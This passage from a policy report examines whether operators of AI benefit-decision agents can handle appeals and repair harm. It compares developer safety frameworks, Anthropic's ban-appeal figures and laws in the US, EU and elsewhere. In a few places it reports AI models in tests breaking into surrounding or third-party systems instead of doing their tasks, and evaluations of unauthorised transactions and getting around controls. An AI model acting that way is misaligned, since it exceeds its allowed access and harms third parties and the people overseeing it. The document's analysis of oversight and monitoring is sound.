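A sent message is the standard example of an action nobody can undo. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message about it stays public. An operator also cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record, a missed treatment or a fraudster's withdrawal of money. After such an action, the operator can do little more than apologise and compensate.

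Sagas also have a weakness when an agent uses them. In a database, a failed step usually produces an error that triggers the compensating actions, but a wrong refusal produces no error because every step ran without failing. The trigger has to come from outside, such as from a successful appeal or a recheck of uncontested refusals. It may come weeks later, after other systems have acted on the result. The compensating actions can also fail, for instance if the claimant's bank account has closed. The software should be able to retry each one safely, so that retrying a back payment doesn't pay the claimant twice.

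There is little public evidence of how well agents' actions can be undone in practice, and Shi and DiFranzo's audit found few clear descriptions of any means of recovery. Besanson's software let no forbidden purchase through in 50 simulated runs when its rules were exact, but those runs tested only prevention. To test repair, testers would have to deliberately let wrong actions through, wait until other systems had used the results, and then measure how much the software corrected and how long it took.

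### What a repair plan must show before launch

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal became so expensive partly because the governments had to work out how to repair the harm after it had happened. Before launch, the operator should show in a repair plan that it can find everyone a fault affects, has the authority to correct their cases together, has money set aside, and can suspend enforcement while it reviews the cases.

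The operator can demonstrate the first of these with a search. Someone picks a cause, such as a payslip format or a version of the instructions, and the operator has to list every decision that relied on it, with contact details and the later effects. If the list takes a month to compile by hand, the operator isn't ready. The search should also cover people who have moved or stopped claiming. At the end of 2025 the Dutch operation still had about 360 assessments open, some because it could not reach the parents or find their new address.

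The people who can see a fault often lack the authority to correct it, so the plan should name an official who may stop the agent, reopen decided cases and pay people who never appealed. It should also state what evidence the official needs before acting. Robodebt continued for about three years after criticism became widespread, so the official probably shouldn't be someone whose budget depends on the agent's savings. If the law allows decisions to be corrected only one at a time, the operator has to get the law changed before launch or have the agent decide fewer cases.

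The amount of money depends heavily on how long a fault could last:

reserve = wrong decisions a week × weeks before anyone notices × average cost of repair

At $500 for each wrong refusal, the payslip fault costs the benefits agency $1.5 million if it lasts three weeks and $13 million if it lasts six months. Faster detection reduces the reserve the agency needs as well as the harm. The $500 covers only the missing benefit, and the Dutch figures suggest that debts, further damages and staff can cost several times as much as the basic compensation. The agency also needs to be able to spend the money promptly. MIRS News reported that the Michigan settlement depended on the legislature approving the $20 million, which it had not set aside.

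Suspending enforcement means that the operator stops collecting a disputed debt, and where possible keeps paying a disputed benefit, until somebody has reviewed the case. This limits the harm to people waiting for a review. Some people will contest a correct decision just to delay its enforcement, so the forecast of contests should assume a higher rate. The operator loses little by collecting a debt late if the claimant can still pay, but it may never recover a benefit paid to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

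The operator can suspend only its own demands. Dutch law gave affected parents a year's pause from their creditors, but it couldn't bind creditors abroad, and 242 parents had to use an emergency procedure to try to prevent an eviction or seizure. An operator that sells debts it is owed to a collection company, or lets an agent report them to other agencies, should have a contract that lets it take back the debts and withdraw the reports. Otherwise the collector may keep writing to the claimant after she has won.

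## What AI companies require before releasing an agent

Few operators train their own AI model. A benefits agency would more likely buy access to one from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and build its agent on that. All three have published safety frameworks that set conditions for their own releases, but the frameworks deal with much larger dangers, such as biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. None makes release conditional on people being able to appeal individual decisions or get them corrected, so the agency cannot assume that the developer has checked for this.

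### What triggers a closer review

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers catastrophic risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or deaths or grave injuries in the thousands. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. All three require stronger safeguards for a model when its capabilities cross a set threshold.

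| Company | Abilities that trigger closer review | Main evidence | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage in high-stakes settings, automated research | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a much more capable model | Later reports cover changes to safeguards |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A report on capabilities and, above a threshold, one on safeguards | OpenAI reviews safeguards that seem to be failing |
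| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, evading oversight | Capability tests and, above a threshold, an assessment of the remaining risk | Monitoring can lead to a new assessment |

The compensation scandals in the last section would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The Dutch repair operation's €6.9 billion and Robodebt's A$2.4 billion are both far below its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Dutch losses would exceed $1 billion, but they came from many decisions over several years and fit none of the framework's four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

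OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or nobody could feasibly remedy it. This criterion makes sense for choosing which catastrophes to prepare for, but it means OpenAI can exclude a slow harm from the framework because a remedy is feasible, without anyone having to show that the remedy exists.

Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. For the risks its framework covers, Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable to deploy if it is below every threshold. But a weak model could stay below them all and still misread more payslips than a powerful one. Anthropic's policy says its threshold for high-stakes settings may one day cover AI systems in government, but the concern there is sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely.

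OpenAI's framework comes closest to setting a condition on expansion. It requires OpenAI to assess a significant change in how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them retrain it, if the change could plausibly take the model past a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A benefits agency that doubled its agent's caseload would not trigger an assessment, because the model's abilities would stay the same.

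### How firmly the companies apply the conditions

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the industry moves.

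Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match those measures. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

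The other two frameworks also take competitors' models into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind considers how much danger its model would add to what is already available. This reasoning has some force for biological weapons, since an attacker could use the other company's model. It doesn't apply to appeals, because a claimant whom one agency wrongly refuses is no better off if another agency's agent also refuses people.

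At each company, insiders judge the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy usually decide, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a report on a highly capable model omits information readers would need to judge the risk. OpenAI's leaders can reject its safety group's recommendations. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that framework's governance section thin and finds that it still relies on internal judgement.

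Even so, a company's own release requirements can delay a valuable product. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. One test tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

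OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after what it calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents being tested broke into a third party's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's later changes, including stronger isolation and wider monitoring. These measures make another break-in less likely but do not remedy the one that happened.

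### Stopping and correcting a model after release

Anthropic's policy has no procedure for withdrawing a released model, but its risk reports must explain how the company will continue to monitor and reduce the risks. Google DeepMind learns from incidents after release, but its framework covers only incidents in the risk areas it has chosen.

OpenAI has a broader plan for safety incidents, which it can learn of from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators or the press. Response teams then contain the incident, look for its cause and work on a lasting solution. Someone harmed by an agent could presumably use a reporting form. If many people reported the same fault, OpenAI might correct it, which would protect others. But the plan gives nobody a right to a new decision, and OpenAI couldn't reverse a government agency's refusal of benefits.

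OpenAI has set something close to the override standards discussed earlier for its own research. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company is willing to set time limits, choose a safe default and pay for both when it considers the danger serious enough. It doesn't say how many alerts arrive or how many people answer them, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff could keep up with a surge.

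A similar monitor watches Astra when customers' agents use tools. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but when a business connects its own software to the model, the task just stops. If this happened in one in 1,000 of the invented benefits agency's 20,000 weekly decisions, 20 claimants a week would be left waiting until the agency found and finished their cases itself.

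### Tests and rules for everyday harm

Developers test for some of the smaller harms agents cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, where the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

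These comparisons are good news for buyers, but an operator can't use them to forecast how many appeals it will get. If the old model's error rate is unknown, hearing that the new model has halved it doesn't tell the operator what the new rate is. Even with half the error rate, a customer that gives the better model three times as much work may end up with 50% more incidents. The tests also measure how often the model does something harmful, but not whether anybody can undo it.

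Usage policies, which customers accept when they buy access, come closest to governing individual decisions. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance, credit and essential government services without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain decisions affecting consumers, in areas such as insurance and finance, before they became final. It also required the customer to disclose its use of AI.

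An agent that refused 6,000 benefit claims a week with nobody involved would break OpenAI's rule. To comply, the invented agency could have a person check each refusal. At ten minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours a week, or 34 reviewers, the same as the minimum number it needs for appeals. At ten seconds each, one person could do the work in about 17 hours, but would probably catch very few mistakes. Both approaches would satisfy a rule that requires review without setting a standard for it. The agency would still receive appeals either way, because a check before the decision doesn't give the claimant a chance to respond to it.

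### Why appeals fall to the deploying business

Developers have good reasons to leave appeals to the business that deploys the agent. The benefits agency knows the eligibility rules, holds the claimant's wage records, and has the legal authority to change the decision. A model developer lacks all three, and it sells the same model to many customers. If 1,000 agencies like the invented one used it, they would receive 405,000 contests a week and need at least 33,750 reviewers. No developer could recruit that many people with the right local knowledge, and claimants might not want a software company to decide their appeals.

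The companies also have a reason to keep their safety frameworks narrow. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and it handles lesser ones elsewhere. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. A framework that covered everyday errors, such as a misread payslip, as well as catastrophes, such as a pandemic, might handle both poorly.

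This arrangement is weak because the developer can assign the work to a customer without checking that the customer can do it. The developer's main means of enforcement is suspending the customer's account, which may protect future claimants but doesn't help those already refused. If the agency has no other way of deciding claims, a suspension also leaves other claimants waiting.

An affected person usually can't appeal to the developer instead. Anthropic's appeal form is for account holders, who must log in with the banned account. According to Anthropic's help page, someone in good standing can also request a review if Anthropic has put their organisation on hold. But a claimant refused by an agency's agent has no account to log in with, and may not know which company's model the agent used.

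A deploying business also can't detect some faults. Suppose a model update causes 20 extra wrong refusals a week at each of 50 agencies. If 40% of those claimants contest, each agency receives about eight more contests a week, too few to stand out from the usual variation around 405. Across all the agencies, 1,000 more people are wrongly refused each week. The developer is best placed to notice this, if customers report their overturned decisions and somebody compares them. Only the developer can correct the model or restore the previous version.

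A sensible division would have the agency hear appeals and repay claimants, and the developer collect error reports, warn customers about updates and correct shared faults. A contract could set a deadline for each of the developer's tasks. The law can also impose duties on either party, regardless of the contract.

### Anthropic's own appeals

A developer that makes decisions about its own users must handle the appeals itself. Anthropic bans accounts that break its rules and publishes how many users appeal. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), versions of its Claude model detect violations and power the enforcement. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, so a person is unlikely to have considered each one carefully.

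The figures come from Anthropic's four half-yearly updates, for late 2024 and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and for late 2025 and early 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
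| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Someone who knew there would be 11.4 million bans could have used late 2025's rate of appeals per ban to predict about 409,000 appeals, within 3% of the actual number. They would have underestimated the overturned bans, since the earlier overturn rate implied about 13,000 and there were 42,000.

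Appeals rose from about 2,000 a week in late 2025 to 15,300 a week in early 2026. If each took five minutes to review, Anthropic would have needed about 6 reviewers at first and 43 later, each working 30 hours a week on appeals. At half an hour per appeal, it would have needed about 34 and then 256. Anthropic publishes neither its staffing nor the time an appeal takes, and software may do some of the work.

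The updates also leave out how many appeals Anthropic has decided, which makes the last column hard to interpret. If it had decided only half of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, it would have overturned 21% of the bans it reviewed, not 11%. Some decisions may also be on appeals filed in an earlier period. Without the number of appeals still open, nobody can use Little's law to estimate the wait.

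The rise in overturned bans could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more lenient, or that they worked through old cases. The figures also don't show how many wrong bans went unchallenged. If 1% of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong, that would be another 110,000 accounts.

Many of the bans may be of fake accounts, which Anthropic doesn't count separately. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million were fake and their creators never appealed. The appeal rate among the remaining users would then be 28%, eight times the apparent rate of 3.5%. Nearly all benefits claimants are real people, so the operator of a benefits agent would be unwise to use 3.5% as an estimate. Since the update for late 2025, Anthropic has also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries as reasons for bans, alongside violations of its usage policy.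 This complicates comparisons with earlier periods, but the list did not change between late 2025 and early 2026, so it can't explain the eightfold rise between those two periods.

Anthropic's count of appeals at least makes it possible to ask these questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise in their safety frameworks to disclose information about capabilities, tests and safeguards, but not a comparable count.

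A notice on Anthropic's help page for banned users is more direct evidence of a shortage of capacity. According to the notice, replies are slower than normal "due to our recent launch and an increase in email volume". It has no date and doesn't give the length of the wait. Most banned users can export their data in the meantime, although Anthropic may restrict what they get.

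## What governments require before automated decisions are used

AI developers mostly leave appeals to the businesses and agencies that deploy agents, and the law often requires those operators to offer them. Some laws also set standards for the review, such as requiring a trained reviewer who can change the result. None of the rules compared here requires an operator to show before launch that it has enough reviewers for the challenges it expects. A few come close by setting deadlines or by requiring the operator to describe its complaints process in advance or publish how many people it employs.

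### The US government's rule for its own agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how US federal agencies are run. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including access to government services. A federal version of the invented benefits agent would be high-impact, and having a person approve its decisions would not necessarily change that.

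Before deploying the AI, the agency has to test it against the outcomes expected in real use and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and a named official has to sign to accept the risk before the AI can be used. The assessment covers matters such as data, costs and civil rights, but the agency doesn't have to forecast how many people will appeal.

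One of the minimum practices requires agencies to give people "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", but only "when appropriate". OMB doesn't say how many days count as "timely". An agency may also extend an existing appeals process instead of building a new one. This avoids duplication, but it lets the agency send appeals of an agent's decisions to an office that is already behind. In 2017, for example, Social Security could have named its badly backlogged disability hearings as the appeals process for a new agent, and anyone who objected could have relied only on the word "timely".

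The memorandum comes closer to the capacity proposal in its rules on expansion. Agencies have to reassess an AI system after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in the scope of its use. Doubling an AI agent's caseload might require a reassessment, depending on how the agency reads "scope".

Agencies can avoid the minimum practices through waivers and pilot exemptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency short of reviewers could try to argue that appeals are such an impediment, though it would have to renew the waiver every year and publish a summary of its reasons. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from any practice that isn't practicable, but a pilot without appeals can't help the agency forecast how many decisions people will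 contest.

The largest gap is in the definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed calculation, so a federal agency could copy it without following any of these practices. The agency would still owe people due process under the Constitution.

### What happened after the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found very uneven results.

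| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use complied, but listed an unfinished independent review |
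| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and gave no comment |

Several agencies stopped or withdrew systems because of the deadline, but reclassifying a system was easier. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, so the change may well have been correct. But an agency that decides for itself whether a system is high-impact can always reclassify it when time runs short.

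An agency that gave no public update may still have followed the rules. Homeland Security was also operating under a partial government shutdown. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that missed the deadline, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't use it to force an agency to hear her appeal.

The inventories are also weak evidence about the agencies that did comply. A completed entry on appeals shows only that an agency has described a process, not how many people have used it, how long they waited, or whether the agency changed any decisions.

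### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. It regulates anyone "doing business in Colorado", so it covers a contractor that runs an agent for a benefits office more clearly than it covers the office itself.

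When software materially influences an adverse decision, the business has 30 days to tell the person and explain the software's role. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. A reviewer who read the agent's summary of a payslip but not the payslip itself would probably not meet these requirements.

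However, the business only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and review becomes more expensive as the software makes more mistakes. If the invented agency's reviewers cost $60 an hour, reviewing 405 contests a week would cost about $61,000, and a fault that doubled the number of contests would raise that to about $122,000. A business could then argue that reviewing them all was unreasonable, even though its own errors had caused the extra work.

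The state's draft rules would limit that argument. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the rules presume that review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need. The law firm Seyfarth describes the proposed review as "a staffed, documented process". Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the software's help. Another law firm, Ogletree, reports that the August draft gave businesses ten days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review.

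The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) would also require regular monitoring of the channel by someone with "the knowledge and ability" to process requests. One qualified person would satisfy this rule, however many requests arrived. The draft would suspend an adverse decision, where possible, while the business corrected wrong data. For a claimant, the suspension could matter more than the deadline, because she would keep her income while she waited.

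### The argument over how many reviews Colorado will need

Businesses have objected to the rules partly because they expect too many requests. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued in July that a right to review routine matters would "overwhelm any realistic compliance regime" and take staff away from people with serious cases. That concern is reasonable, since time spent on trivial complaints leaves less for someone who has lost a job. But the law already excludes routine decisions that don't affect a person's access to something important.

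Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said that the October draft still went beyond the law on human review. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or else for staged deadlines. It also complained that the state had published no numerical estimate of compliance costs. Such an estimate would need a forecast of review requests, which businesses are better placed to make because they know how many people they turn down.

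The number of requests also depends on which decisions the law covers. Under the October draft, the state would presume that software had influenced a decision if a person looked at its output and reached the same result. The business could rebut this by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalises accurate software, since a careful reviewer will often agree with its output. But without a presumption like this, a business could escape the law by having an employee spend ten seconds approving each refusal.

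The state has few people to check any of this. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the legislature provided $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

Enforcement may also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law itself. According to LawFuel, a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI will file that request only after the state finishes its rules. Businesses could therefore have to provide reviews from 1 January, before anyone can enforce that duty.

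### California's choice between an appeal and an opt-out

California's rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must either let people opt out of an automated decision or offer them an appeal to someone who can overturn it. Some decisions on hiring and admissions are exempt. The rules apply only to businesses that are fairly large or handle a lot of personal data. Unlike Colorado's law, they don't cover insurance or public benefits (DLA Piper, 2026).

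Both options need staff, but someone who opts out needs a person to decide the case from the beginning, while someone who appeals needs one only after an adverse decision. If 5% of the invented agency's 20,000 weekly claimants opted out, its staff would have to decide 1,000 cases a week. That is more than twice the 405 contests it expects, although a first decision may take less time than an appeal. A business that chose the opt-out because it sounded simpler could therefore need more staff.

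A business can avoid the choice if each decision involves a person who understands the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. Human involvement is less likely to exempt a business in Colorado, because the state's law also covers software that only guides or assists a decision.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that decides eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article sets no maximum workload, though a court might read "support" to include enough colleagues to share the work.

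Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the capacity proposal. Public bodies and some private operators must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must state how often the operator will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how people will oversee it, and what the operator will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The operator must then notify the regulator of the results.

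The invented agency would therefore have to report that it makes 20,000 decisions a week and describe its appeals process in the same document, but it wouldn't have to compare the two. It could truthfully describe an appeals office with one reviewer, and the regulator would receive the assessment without having to approve it. The EU's AI Office is responsible for a template for these assessments. If the template required the expected number of complaints and the number that staff can decide, operators would have to make the comparison, though the Act still wouldn't forbid a launch when staff could decide fewer complaints than expected.

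Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The explanation helps them prepare a challenge, but the article gives them no right to a new decision.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14, 26 and 27 will apply to systems like a benefits agent from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

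A benefits agency that launched an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the rules applied. The agency could also expand the agent's use during that time, since handling more claims with the same software is not clearly a change of design.

The postponement did not cover Article 86, and *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* set the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, an operator could argue that no system counts as high-risk and so the right doesn't apply.

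### Europe's older right to contest a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally barred decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. An AI agent that decides public benefits claims would usually need authorisation in national law, so a claimant's rights would depend on the safeguards in that law.

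Operators can try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only recommends refusals if staff almost always accept its recommendations.

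The GDPR also requires an organisation to tell people within one month what it has done about a request, though it can take two more months if necessary because of "the complexity and number of the requests". European data protection authorities accept in their guidance on access requests that a sudden surge can justify an extension, but they expect an organisation that handles a lot of data to be able to meet the deadline in normal conditions. That expectation is close to a capacity standard, but it comes from guidance on a different right, and no one checks before launch whether an organisation can meet it.

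### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on handling complaints in bulk. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely" and "diligent" way, under the supervision of qualified staff, and can't decide them by automated means alone. Small companies are mostly exempt.

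The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million platform decisions under these rules through the platforms' own systems, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. As with health insurance appeals, the 30% doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because users contest only a small share of the billions of decisions platforms make each year. A platform may also restore a post because that is cheaper than arguing about it.

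Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes were a tiny fraction of all complaints and probably not typical of them.

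The Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and the median time they took to decide a complaint. The largest platforms must also report how many people work on moderation in each EU language, including on complaints. Outsiders can use these figures to do the staffing calculation roughly, which is impossible for nearly every other automated decision. But platforms publish the figures only after users have waited for their complaints to be decided.

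Of all these rules, the one for the independent bodies comes closest to requiring proof of capacity before launch. A national regulator may certify such a body only if the body has demonstrated that it can settle disputes in a "swift, efficient and cost-effective manner". The rule specifies no volume, and it applies to the small organisations that hear appeals, not to the platforms that make billions of decisions. Even so, it shows that legislators are willing to ask for this kind of evidence in advance.

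The Commission has also tested whether a complaints channel works. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals processes broke the Act because users apparently couldn't add explanations or evidence.

### Four other countries

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to use fully automated decisions. Since February 2026, an organisation can rely on them in most cases if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The UK's data protection regulator advises that a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to disagree with the software's decision and shouldn't routinely follow it. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within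 30 days and then respond without undue delay. An organisation could meet the 30-day limit with an automatic email, so meeting it is little evidence that the organisation can handle the complaints.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The level depends partly on reversibility, ranging from brief effects that are easy to undo to permanent ones. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. For appeals, the directive requires only that departments tell people about any recourse they already have.

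Robodebt gave Australia more reason than most countries to regulate automated decisions, but the law has changed little so far. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the commission's recommendations in full or in principle. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate. People who received Robodebt letters would have learned from such a policy that a computer was involved, but they would have gained no new way to challenge the debt.

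Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, check that this approval remains effective, and introduce agents gradually. It gives much less advice on appeals by people whom an agent has harmed, so an operator could follow all of it and still have nobody to answer their complaints.

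### What happens when an operator misses a deadline

A deadline indirectly requires enough review capacity, because an operator with too few reviewers will eventually miss it. But the first miss can come long after the shortage begins. Suppose the invented agency had to complete reviews within 45 days, as in Colorado's August draft, and contests doubled to 810 a week. With 38 reviewers, its backlog would grow by 354 a week. Claimants who filed in the first eight weeks would still get decisions on time, and the agency would not miss a deadline until about week 15.

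Colorado's attorney general usually has to give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Even if the attorney general sent the notice on the day of the first late decision, the state could not sue until about week 23, when more than 8,000 people would be waiting. Checking the agency's staffing in the first week would have revealed the shortage.

The agency could also meet every deadline with the same 38 people by cutting the average review from 2.5 hours to 1.4. A deadline therefore needs a standard for the review, and someone has to check a sample of decisions against that standard.

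Whether a penalty works depends on who can impose it and whether the operator can respond. The Dutch government kept missing court deadlines for compensating parents, even when each missed deadline cost it money, because it didn't have enough staff. The EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which is a stronger incentive for a company than for a government agency that would pay the fine from public funds. M-25-21's sanction, which is to stop using the AI, is better suited to an overloaded appeals office because it also keeps the AI's mistakes from adding to the queue.

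Some rules protect the person who is waiting instead of punishing the operator. If a Medicare Advantage insurer misses the deadline for deciding an appeal, the case must go to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. The insurer can't defeat an appeal by ignoring it, but the reviewer needs enough staff to take on the extra work. Colorado's proposal goes further. It would suspend a decision while the business corrects wrong data, so the business would bear the consequences of its own delay.

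| Rule | Must a channel exist? | Must it work? | Closest thing to a capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, "when appropriate" | Review must be "timely" | Impact assessment before use |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" | Trained reviewer with authority and evidence | 45-day limit in draft rules |
| California, from January 2027 | An appeal or an opt-out | Reviewer can overturn the decision | People who opt out need another way to get a decision |
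| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Operator must describe its complaint arrangements | Overseers need competence, authority and support | Operator must state how often it will use the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | A person must be able to intervene | One month to respond, with two more if needed |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Qualified staff, not automation alone | Published staffing and times; independent bodies must show they are swift |
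| UK data law | Yes | A person must be able to intervene | 30 days to acknowledge a complaint |
| Canadian directive | Existing recourse only | A person decides the most serious cases | Published assessment before use |
| Australian privacy change | No | No | None |
| Singapore's agent framework | No, voluntary | Advises checks on human approval | Advises gradual introduction |

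## Setting the launch condition and testing it

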